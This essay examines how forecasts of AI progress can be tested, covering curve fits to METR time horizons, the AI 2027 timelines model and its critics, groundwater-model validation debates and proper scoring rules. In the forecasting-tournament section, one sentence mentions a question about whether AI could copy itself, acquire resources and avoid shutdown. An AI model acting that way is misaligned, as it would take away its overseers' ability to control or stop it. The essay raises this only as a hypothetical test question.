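Suppose model A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of a certain year and model B gives it 1%. If the year ends without AGI, the likelihood ratio of A to B is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91. Someone who began by thinking the models equally likely to be right would then give A a probability of 48%. If AGI does arrive, the ratio is 10 and A's probability rises to 91%. AGI's arrival would therefore be strong evidence for A, but both models give it a low probability.

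Each year without AGI is also only weak evidence against a model that gave it a higher chance. If model A gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and model B gave it 1%, it would take about 24 years without AGI for the likelihood ratio of A to B to fall to a tenth.

Models that predict a narrow range of dates are easier to test. The original AI 2027 timelines model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%. If none arrives by then, the likelihood ratio relative to a sceptic who gave 2% would be 0.46 for the original and 0.71 for the corrected version, so the corrections made the forecast harder to refute by making it more cautious.

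### Two curves through the same points

In the critique that contained the backcast of that model, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% time horizons. Both curves are superexponential and both have three adjustable numbers. With the horizon H in minutes and t in years, they are

superexponential with a fixed shrinkage: H = 9.5 × (1 − 0.0838t ÷ 0.3855)^(−7.92)

quadratic: H = 9.5 × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

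The shrinking curve has the same form as AI 2027's. Its first doubling takes 0.3855 years, and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before, so the curve becomes infinite after 0.3855 ÷ 0.0838 = 4.6 years. The quadratic curve also accelerates but never becomes infinite. Counting from April 2025, it reaches a horizon of 1.5 months in mid-2029 and 10 years in mid-2031, matching titotal's dates.

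The table compares the two, using months of 167 working hours:

| Date | Shrinking curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| May 2026 | 80 minutes | 53 minutes |
| May 2027 | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| May 2028 | 6 months | 32 hours |
| May 2029 | 2,600 years | 1.4 months |
| November 2029 | infinite | 4 months |

Five years before the start date, the curves agree almost exactly with each other and with METR's value for GPT-3. They differ by a factor of 1.5 one year after the start date, and by a factor of about 22,000 four years after it.

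METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 186 minutes. That is 2.3 times the shrinking curve's prediction and 3.5 times the quadratic curve's. Part of the gap may arise because METR has since enlarged its task set, while titotal used the original. The larger set raised the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.11 and that of GPT-5 by 1.55. If it affected 80% horizons similarly, Mythos Preview's horizon on the original tasks would be between 120 and 168 minutes, still above both curves.

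The strength of this evidence for the shrinking curve depends on the size of the expected error. Suppose errors are normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling to cover measurement error and the scatter of systems around any trend. The likelihood ratio in favour of the shrinking curve is then 2.5 without an adjustment for the tasks and 1.7 with the largest adjustment. Starting from even odds, the probability of the shrinking curve rises to 71% in the first case and 63% in the second.

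With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the ratios are 38 and 8. But without the adjustment, the observation would be more than two standard deviations from the shrinking curve and more than three from the quadratic one. Both predictions would be poor, so a high ratio would show only that the quadratic curve's was worse.

An earlier data point shows how both sides can claim the same evidence. When METR first published its graph, Kokotajlo predicted that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last, and he soon pointed out that new systems were above the exponential trend. Nearly a year later, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up and AI 2027's superexponential had not. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. METR's original trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, gives 37 minutes for that date. AI 2027's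 superexponential curve gives 52 minutes, even before allowing for AI speeding up research. The measured value is between the two predictions and within ordinary measurement error of both.

### Six stories that fit the data

titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data, while endorsing none of them. The table gives the dates at which each reaches the two requirements for a superhuman coder in AI 2027's forecast, Jurkovic's 1.5 months and Lifland's 10 years:

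| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the oldest systems don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently (the quadratic curve) | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
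| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest stories have almost certainly failed, because they required a horizon of about 250 working hours by mid-2026 and METR's value in May was about three. The remaining stories still give dates from 2027 to never. The last story's 10-hour limit was arbitrary, so anyone who favors that story can raise it.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building models, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of several well-fitting models to believe. In the forum discussion of titotal's post, one commenter suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows, and giving little weight to AI 2027's model.

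A more formal analysis of newer data reached a similar result. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a method from educational testing that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then used four models of how ability grows over time. The linear model corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, the quadratic model corresponds to accelerating growth, the power-law model can produce either, and the fourth model levels off.

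All four fitted about equally well and predicted withheld results with similar accuracy. For 50% horizons, they gave these mean dates, with 95% intervals:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
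| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic versions reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. The analysis used 125 years as a possible requirement for the Automated Coder. Each interval is calculated assuming its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

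The analysis also tried a version in which ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Fitting it to the data hardly changed the probability assigned to each date, so the estimate was essentially the analyst's starting assumption. The data were still of some use, because the power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth and the fit gave no support to that. Thomas Kwa of METR commented that the record back to 2019 would probably favour the linear version and a slightly accelerating power law. A refit that included the older systems didn't change the overall picture.

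### Where the information is lost

titotal counted only 11 systems in METR's original data, while a full version of AI 2027's simpler method had about nine parameters. With so few points, even a third parameter is enough to produce the disagreement between titotal's two curves. Other measures can add observations, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for acceleration in METR's horizons alongside an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks. These are not fully separate sources of evidence, because a new training method can raise both at once.

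A free parameter can also represent something the data don't yet show, such as a ceiling. When titotal fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, and estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI was already near its maximum score. titotal didn't believe this, and the record score kept rising. AI 2027's forecasters had instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0, well above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates, but every ceiling in that range guaranteed that AI would pass the best human, while a ceiling of 1.4 would have ruled it out.

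Noise is especially serious for 80% horizons, on which AI 2027's forecasts depend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve relating success to task length. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.7, it is about a seventh. Success on very long tasks can even lower a system's 80% horizon by making the fitted curve shallower, as METR has acknowledged. METR originally included the 80% figure mainly as a check on the 50% one.

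People also disagree about what an 80% horizon means. It can be the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. Under the second definition, unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the formal analysis gave about 110 minutes by the average-task definition and 5 minutes by the random-task one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition was correct, but his model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the analysis had exaggerated the variation in difficulty by including tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

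If such an error affects all systems equally, it moves the forecast by only about a year, but it makes any single comparison between a curve and a measured horizon very imprecise.

Even a real acceleration in the data may have more than one explanation. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training ended, and Grok 3 one month after. If this drop in release delays is typical, two years between release dates correspond to two and a half years of development, and progress looks 25% faster than it was. titotal made this objection to the AI 2027 team, who had cited shorter release delays as a reason to expect superexponential growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

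Rival views also share many near-term predictions. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and might still fail at mundane tasks. When both sides expect AI to reach the top of a benchmark, that result has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely favors either view.

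Near-term evidence is least able to test the time horizon that a model requires for the final event, a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months and Lifland's of 10 years differ by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings. Both predicted that an AI with a three-hour horizon would not be a superhuman coder, so the measurement from May 2026 does not help determine which of them is right. The same will be true of any horizon shorter than 1.5 months.

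### When will two curves come apart?

Before waiting for data, forecasters can calculate when the data will be useful. Let d be the gap between two curves in doublings and s the standard deviation of the error in one observation. If one of the curves is right and errors are normal on a log scale, then on average

ln(likelihood ratio in favour of the right curve) = d² ÷ 2s²

A likelihood ratio of 10 requires a gap of about 2.15 standard deviations. titotal's two curves reach that gap in October 2026 if the standard deviation, s, is half a doubling, and in June 2027 if it is one doubling.

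Forecasters will also refit their curves, which delays the date. If both curves moved up to pass through the May 2026 measurement, the gap between them would return to zero and would not exceed an error of one doubling until September 2027.

Testing four systems would halve the gap between predictions needed to tell rival models apart if the results were independent. Results for systems from the same period rarely are, so the gain is usually smaller.

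METR's tasks may become too short to measure new models before the curves separate. In June 2027, the original shrinking curve reaches an 80% horizon of 26 hours, and METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. At that length, s would be much larger than one doubling. A useful test therefore requires someone to build longer tasks well before the curves diverge.

### Do better short-term forecasters agree about the long term?

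If models can't be separated directly, the track records of the people who believe them might help. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk in its 2022 tournament, in which participants forecast both near-term events and existential risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

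Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so the results give no reason to prefer one group's view of long-term risk to the other's. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI benchmarks are some evidence that they underestimated the speed of AI progress. Those errors are weaker evidence about the danger from AI, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that people will keep control of AI. Skill at forecasting the price of carbon capture is even less relevant to that danger.

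The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most.

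None of the questions came close to settling the dispute. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The arithmetic of odds helps explain why. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 0.25 and the sceptics' were 0.0012, a ratio of about 208. If both groups agree on how much more likely an observation is in a world heading for catastrophe, they multiply their odds by the same number, and the ratio doesn't change. Evidence ten times as likely in such a world would raise the concerned group's estimate to 71% and the sceptics' to 1.2%, widening the gap in percentage points. Equally strong evidence against catastrophe would lower the estimates to 2.4% and 0.012%.

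A question is more useful when the groups' reasons lead them to expect different answers. Someone who thinks AI will remain unable to act independently and someone who thinks it will soon escape control should give very different probabilities that evaluators will find AI can copy itself. But many sceptics may expect capable AI and think that people will manage it. That finding would not surprise them, and the groups would disagree about a later question instead.

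### Observations that would discriminate

Some forecasts are specific enough to fail quickly. The position paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and found that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. On such a curve, the horizon can at most double after that point. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes what appears to be the same forecast, made in early 2026, and reports that the next model released departed from it. The post compares this failure to the World Energy Outlook's projections that growth in solar power would level off, which were repeated year after year while installations kept rising.

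A single system was enough to refute that particular curve, because the curve left so little room for further growth. Progress could still level off later, since an S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point would also fit the new system. But each time defenders of a plateau have to move it, a model that predicted continued growth becomes more credible relative to theirs.

A long stall would be strong evidence against continued exponential growth. The formal analysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months under exponential growth, or 2.8 doublings a year. If horizons stopped growing for a year and the error were one doubling, the data would favor a model that had predicted the plateau over the exponential one by a likelihood ratio of about 50. Evaluators would first have to rule out that growth only appeared to stop because the test had run out of hard tasks.

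The most useful measurement for testing takeoff models is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the models disagree about this before the final event. In the corrected AI 2027 model, research runs at 1.87 times its normal speed halfway to the superhuman coder. A rival model might put the speed-up at that stage at only 1.1. A study that measured it with a standard error of 0.2 would typically give a likelihood ratio above 1,000 in favour of the right model, but with a standard error of 0.5 the ratio would typically be only about 3. Surveys and small trials have standard errors closer to 0.5, and their biases could easily be larger than that.

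Even a precise measurement of how much AI speeds up research at one stage would leave part of the dispute open, because a sceptic could accept the figure and still expect diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power to prevent a rapid takeoff. To test that expectation, researchers would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly and check whether algorithms improved faster as it grew.

Kokotajlo said in advance that fourfold revenue growth in 2026 would point to shorter timelines and twofold growth to longer ones. That makes the result harder to reinterpret later, but to work out how far to update, each side would also have to publish the probability it gives each outcome. If those who expect AGI soon gave fourfold growth a 40% chance and those who expect it late gave it 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 4. If both gave threefold growth the same chance, that result wouldn't favor either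 view.

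## Can a numerical model of an open system be validated at all?

Near-term data rarely separate rival curves for AI progress, and an argument from the 1990s implies that no amount of past data could prove any of them right. The argument came from the earth sciences. The US government wanted to use computer models of groundwater to show whether nuclear waste buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay contained. Regulators asked for "validated" models, and modellers claimed to have them. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, and they thought the same was true of many economic models.

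### Verification, validation and confirmation

Verifying a model means showing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where all the components have been independently established and are known to be correct. Mathematical proofs meet this standard because mathematicians fix the meaning of every symbol. An algorithm inside a model may meet it too.

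A model of an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water, is an open system. The modeller divides the ground into blocks, often tens of metres or kilometres across, and needs to know how easily water flows through each one. Geologists measure this on a much smaller scale and in only a few places, so the modeller has to infer the rest. Geologists would have to mine out the whole region to know every value perfectly, and more drilling wouldn't close the system because closely spaced boreholes can change the flow.

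Validation is a weaker claim than verification. Oreskes and colleagues compare it to a contract, which is valid as long as nothing has nullified it. In this sense, a model is valid if it is internally consistent and has no known or detectable flaws. A general-purpose computer program can pass this test, but its results for a particular site also depend on the inputs. Oreskes and colleagues object to official definitions that claim far more, such as the US Department of Energy's, which defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

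Confirmation is what modellers can achieve. An observation confirms a model if it matches what the model predicted. This makes the model more probable, especially if the successes are numerous and varied, but it never proves the model true. To claim proof is to commit a fallacy called affirming the consequent:

- If the model is right, the water table will fall by two metres.
- The water table fell by two metres.
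- Therefore, the model is right.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a different model might also have predicted two metres.

Their criticism also applies to tests on withheld data. Some hydrologists tuned a model on half of their record, compared it with the other half, and called that comparison "verification". The model usually matched the withheld half poorly, so they adjusted the parameters again. That made the withheld half part of the fitting data, so it could no longer be used to test the model.

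### How a wrong model keeps fitting

Every prediction depends on a main theory and on many auxiliary assumptions about inputs, boundaries and measurements. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," but goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The statement was sincere but incomplete. Similarly, when a forecast fails, modellers know that something is wrong but not whether it is the theory or an assumption, and they usually adjust the assumptions until the model fits. A successful forecast can also be misleading, because two wrong assumptions may cancel out.

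The hydrologist Keith Beven uses the term equifinality for the existence of many models that represent a system acceptably well. A simple aquifer shows how it arises:

yearly fall in water level = (pumping − recharge) ÷ storage

Pumping and recharge are depths of water spread over the whole area, and storage is the share of the aquifer's volume that drains as the level falls. Suppose that farmers have always pumped 10 cm a year and the level has always fallen by 50 cm a year. Nobody has measured recharge or storage. The following three combinations all fit the record perfectly:

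| Recharge | Storage | Pumping stays at 10 cm | Pumping doubles | Pumping stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.20 | falls 50 cm | falls 100 cm | no change |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | falls 50 cm | falls 150 cm | rises 50 cm |
| 8 cm | 0.04 | falls 50 cm | falls 300 cm | rises 200 cm |

Another fifty years of data at the same rate of pumping would not distinguish them, but one year of doubled pumping would. The value of a record therefore depends less on its length than on how much conditions varied while it was made.

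*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) describes Beven's response, which is to stop looking for a single correct model. Beven sets limits on acceptable error, rejects the models that exceed them, and predicts with the rest. In the example, he would forecast a fall of between one and three metres a year if pumping doubled. Giving a range is more honest than choosing one row, but the range covers only the models that somebody thought to include.

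### What happened when groundwater forecasts came due

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had reached a similar conclusion from three case histories, in South Dakota, New Mexico and California. In each, calibration (tuning a model until it matches the record) did not produce a unique solution. They wanted hydrologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification". In *Ground-water models* (Bredehoeft and Konikow, 1993), they added that the public takes "valid" to mean correct, however many caveats the modellers attach.

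The US Geological Survey (USGS) agreed. Its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) asked staff to use terms such as "history matching" instead, but conceded that new words wouldn't change how much confidence a model deserved.

By then, hydrologists had begun to audit old forecasts by comparing them with measurements once the forecast date had passed. Oreskes and colleagues cite a 1992 review of five such audits, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, though some had matched the past well. The sample is small, and Oreskes and colleagues don't say how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate, but individual audits give more detail about what went wrong.

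A modeller calibrated a groundwater model of central Arizona on about 40 years of data, from 1923 to 1964, and used it to forecast water levels for the next ten years. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked the forecast at 77 wells. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average. The modeller had assumed the wrong amount of pumping, which explains the average error. It doesn't explain why the errors varied so much between wells, with a standard deviation of 47 feet, because the largest errors weren't where the pumping assumptions were worst. Konikow suspected the model's structure, which treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land surface.

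A 1965 model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska seemed to do much better, predicting water-level declines for 1982 that were similar in size to the measured ones. But USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* explains that the modeller had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would pump. With the true figure, the model would have predicted far larger declines than occurred. Its storage value was apparently too low, and it underestimated how much of the pumped water would come from other sources, such as streams. These errors made the predicted declines too large, but the low pumping estimate offset them, so the model would have seemed successful to anyone who compared only the forecast with the outcome.

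The model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota was wrong in its basic concept. It attributed 98 to 99% of the pumped water to leakage from the aquifer above. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts that share at 33%, with another 35 to 53% flowing in sideways through the aquifer itself.

Conceptual errors are hard to detect before the forecast date because modellers can often calibrate a model well enough even when its concept is wrong (Bredehoeft, 2003, *From Models to Performance Assessment*). *The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005) estimates from limited data that new evidence overturns the underlying concept in 20 to 30% of model analyses. Bredehoeft saw no ready remedy except to collect as many kinds of data as possible and remain willing to change the concept.

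Some forecasts did well. Engineers building a motorway in Denmark needed to know how much water they would have to pump out to lower a shallow water table. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* reports that the original predictions were close to what happened, even though much about the ground was unknown. In one calibration in the paper's appendix, the 95% interval for how easily water flows sideways through glacial clay spans 25 orders of magnitude. The calibration data evidently contained almost no information about that parameter, so a useful forecast doesn't require every parameter to be right.

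These cases show that wrong inputs, parameters and concepts can all spoil a forecast, sometimes together. They can't show how often each kind of error occurs, because hydrologists chose which forecasts to audit. Errors in estimates of future pumping matter especially for long forecasts, because even a perfect model of the aquifer would have needed a forecast of how much farmers would pump.

### Is it enough for a model to be fit for its purpose?

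Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in the same year. As Andréassian recounts, they pointed out that groundwater models are based on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously doubts, and on Darcy's law, a well-tested relationship between water pressure and flow. The uncertain parts are the parameters and the shape of the aquifer. Comparing a model with data not used to fit it can increase confidence in those parts, and they asked for no more than that. Oreskes and colleagues called this position commendably honest, but expected the public to react very differently to it than to claims about "verified" models.

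Other critics thought the argument set the wrong standard. In a review of ecological modellers' practices, Rykiel (1996) found that some considered validation essential and others impossible. He proposed that a model is valid if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. Whether its theory is true is a separate question, and the answer is always provisional. Specialists in computer simulation often define validity similarly, and reserve "verification" for checking that a program does what its designer intended.

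An audit of a clean-up system at a military ammunition plant supports this view. Engineers had used a model to place wells that would stop polluted groundwater from spreading. *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* (Andersen and Lu, 2003) found that, about a year after the system started, it was containing the pollution over the required area. The model was good enough for designing the system, even though it described the aquifer poorly. Water levels had changed less than predicted, and the model's hydraulic properties were probably wrong by a factor of two to five.

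The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this into a general account of model evaluation, the adequacy-for-purpose view. She argues that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and that adequacy also depends on who will use the model and how. Evidence counts only if it bears on whether the model is adequate in this sense. A model that matches average water levels perfectly may still be useless for predicting where a pollutant will travel.

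Oreskes and colleagues had objected to an early version of this idea. Modellers at Yucca Mountain wanted to show only that their models were adequate for complying with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. Oreskes and colleagues also warned that modellers can relax a performance target after finding they can't meet it, and asked who decides what is acceptable. A partial answer is to have someone other than the modeller set the purpose and the allowed error before the test. Forecasts for decades ahead pose a harder problem. Containment at the ammunition plant could be checked after a year, but nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for predicting 2060 by checking its prediction for 2027.

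### How much support does a passed test give?

Oreskes and colleagues ruled out proving a model true, but they accepted that observations can make it more probable. Observations support a model more strongly if a wrong model would have failed to match them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed an error, had there been one.

Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of being right, and a right model passes a test 95% of the time. If wrong models pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is right only to 51%. If wrong models pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%. The predictions could match the data equally closely in both cases.

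The hydrologist Vít Klemeš designed a ladder of increasingly severe tests in 1986. Andréassian lists its four levels:

1. Calibrate the model on one period and test it on another.
2. Calibrate it on one river basin and test it on a neighbouring one.
3. Calibrate it on a dry period and test it on a wet one, or on a cold period and then a warm one.
4. Change both the basin and the conditions.

All three versions of the simple aquifer would pass the first test if pumping stayed constant, so passing it would not show which was right. The third test could eliminate at least two of them if pumping had changed enough between the periods. Oreskes and colleagues likewise favoured testing a model in varied circumstances, including some it was not built for. They disagreed with modellers who thought such tests wasted resources because a failure might lead people to reject a model that was adequate for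 the task.

Klemeš told Andréassian years later that modellers, especially those with a product to sell, would avoid his tests because they knew their models would not pass. Andréassian and his colleagues nevertheless argued for "crash tests", in which hydrologists push models beyond their limits.

Even a severe test may support only part of a model. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets well for centuries, although its account of how they moved was wrong. Andréassian therefore separates a model's predictive power from its explanatory power. He follows the ecologist Hal Caswell, who argued in 1976 that modellers could validate a model as a predictor while refuting it as a theory. The distinction matters most when conditions change, because a predictor that works for the wrong reasons may then fail without warning, while a correct theory may still apply.

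### Does the argument apply to all of science?

Oreskes and colleagues wrote about numerical models, but their argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, and they say themselves that none can ever be verified. Physicists and doctors also rely on auxiliary assumptions, and a successful drug trial doesn't prove a theory of how the drug works. Neither a groundwater model nor a well-tested law of physics can be proven, so the absence of proof is no reason to trust the model less than the law.

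They also maintain that a failed prediction shows a model to be faulty in some way, while a successful one never shows it to be right. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a failed prediction proves only that something in the combination of theory, inputs and measurements is wrong. The main claim may survive, as their own example of the rainy day shows. They acknowledge in their notes that scientists routinely save a theory by modifying it, and that philosophers still disagree about when this becomes unacceptable.

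Some of the difficulties they describe are nevertheless much worse for long forecasts of changing systems. For example, an error too small to notice in the record can become large later, just as titotal's two time-horizon curves matched each other over the past and then diverged.

The system itself may also change. USGS notes that audits commonly find the calibration period was too short to capture important processes. A process that hardly matters while pumping is light may dominate once pumping is heavy, and a model built from the early record will leave it out. The population formula of 1960 similarly worked for three decades and then failed as growth slowed. More careful fitting to the early data wouldn't have prevented either failure.

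Testing a model repeatedly can show forecasters how far to trust it, even though it doesn't prove the model true. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but someone who forecasts a single event decades away gets one outcome, too late to improve the forecast. Physicists can isolate a mechanism in a laboratory and vary one condition at a time, but nobody can do this with a whole economy.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that the value of models is mainly heuristic, meaning that they guide further study. A model can add support to a hypothesis that other evidence has partly established, reveal discrepancies in other models, and show which missing measurement would matter most. In the simple aquifer, a hydrologist using the model would measure recharge or storage instead of recording the water level for another decade. Oreskes and colleagues consider models most useful for challenging accepted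 ideas, and advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to validate a result chosen in advance.

### The defence of flawed models

The same dispute arose over the AI 2027 timelines model. titotal, the physicist who ran it backward, wrote that physicists take a model seriously only if it has a strong conceptual justification or has been checked against existing data. titotal found that the model had very little empirical validation and considered its superexponential curve unjustified. titotal was asking for confirmation or a well-supported theory, not proof, so pointing out that models can't be verified doesn't answer the criticism.

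Lifland replied that he would like more empirical validation, but that it wasn't feasible for a model that included all the important factors. He called the model the least bad one available and argued that publishing it opened the team's reasoning to criticism. The second point is good, since titotal could find the faulty speed equation only because the model was public. The first is weaker because, as one reader objected, a model can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough to rely on. The reader also thought that a model with so many hand-picked parameters mainly reflects the intuitions of the people who picked them.

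Lifland agreed that the model's number of free parameters was a reason to distrust it. He denied that it merely reflected the team's existing beliefs, because it had changed his own forecast dates, and Kokotajlo had moved his to 2028 in large part because of it. This fits the heuristic role that Oreskes and colleagues describe. But a model's errors can also change people's minds, and this one had a bug that made progress look faster.

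Another defender saw the model as a check that a scenario written for other reasons didn't contradict known trends. This use is more modest, but the check is easy to pass because, as a critic pointed out, anyone with enough free parameters can find a trend to match almost any scenario.

Someone who works on AI governance offered another defence, that even a flawed forecast could help people act sensibly. titotal had advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and the defender replied that such plans may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise, and a compromise could be poor in both cases. The defender also argued that doing nothing relies on a model too, usually an unstated one in which life goes on as before.

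Whether a flaw in a model changes a decision depends on how close the decision is. Suppose preparing early costs $1 million and brings a benefit worth $20 million if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of this is above 5%. The original AI 2027 model put the chance at about 55% and the corrected one at about 30%, so preparing is worthwhile under either, and much vaguer reasoning would have led to the same decision. If preparing costs $8 million, the chance has to be above 40%. Preparing is then worthwhile under the original model but not under the corrected one, so the flaw would have reversed the decision in the case where someone needed a model to make it.

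## How can a model be scored when its main output lies decades away?

Before relying on a flawed model, people would like to see how well it has forecast so far. Forecasters measure this with proper scoring rules, which on average give the best score to someone who reports what they truly believe. The best known are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, then

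Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it doesn't

log score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both rules. Errors raise the Brier score and push the log score below zero. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Claiming 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and claiming 50% would raise it to 0.25. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Giving 0% to an event that then happens results in a Brier score of 1 but a log score of negative infinity.

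Both formulas need an outcome, so a forecast that gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 can't be scored until transformative AI arrives or 2050 ends.

### Scoring the years as they pass

A forecast that spreads probability over many years can start losing points immediately. Each year without the event costs a model the probability it had placed on that year. Suppose that one invented timeline, Fast, gives the event a 10% chance of arriving in the first year, 20% in the second and 20% in the third. Another, Slow, gives 2%, 2% and 3%. If nothing happens, the scores are:

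| Year | Fast: chance, given no event so far | Fast: log score | Slow: chance, given no event so far | Slow: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.11 | 2.0% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 22% | −0.25 | 2.0% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 29% | −0.34 | 3.1% | −0.03 |
| Total | | −0.69 | | −0.07 |

The totals are the logarithms of the probabilities the timelines gave to three years without the event, 50% for Fast and 93% for Slow. Slow scores 0.62 higher, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the event had arrived in the third year, Fast would have scored −1.61 and Slow −3.51, a gap three times as large in Fast's favor.

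Until the event happens, the method gives better scores to later forecasts. A model that assigns the event zero probability gets a perfect score every year until it happens, when the score becomes infinitely bad.

Scoring also needs an event that outsiders can recognise. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival date of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If there is no Automated Coder by April 2030, Kokotajlo will score −2.3 and Lifland about −0.7, a likelihood ratio of about five in Lifland's favour. But they define the Automated Coder by whether an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and no company has to make that choice in public.

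The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slows development, the forecasters can fairly say that this assumption failed, and someone will have to decide how much slowing is enough to break it.

### Judging a forecaster one step at a time

Forecasters revise their dates, so a scorer must decide which version to use. One answer is the prequential approach (from "predictive" and "sequential"), which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984. It judges a forecasting system only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Each forecast is scored on the next step, the system can be updated with the result before the next forecast, and the scores are added up. The rolling-origin test applies the same idea to past data.

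Adding up the scores of successive forecasts stops a forecaster from escaping old errors by revising. Suppose someone announces every January that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving that year. After five years without AGI, nothing has yet contradicted the latest forecast, but the total log score is 5 × ln 0.8, or −1.12. A single forecast that gave AGI a 67% chance of arriving within those five years would have received the same score.

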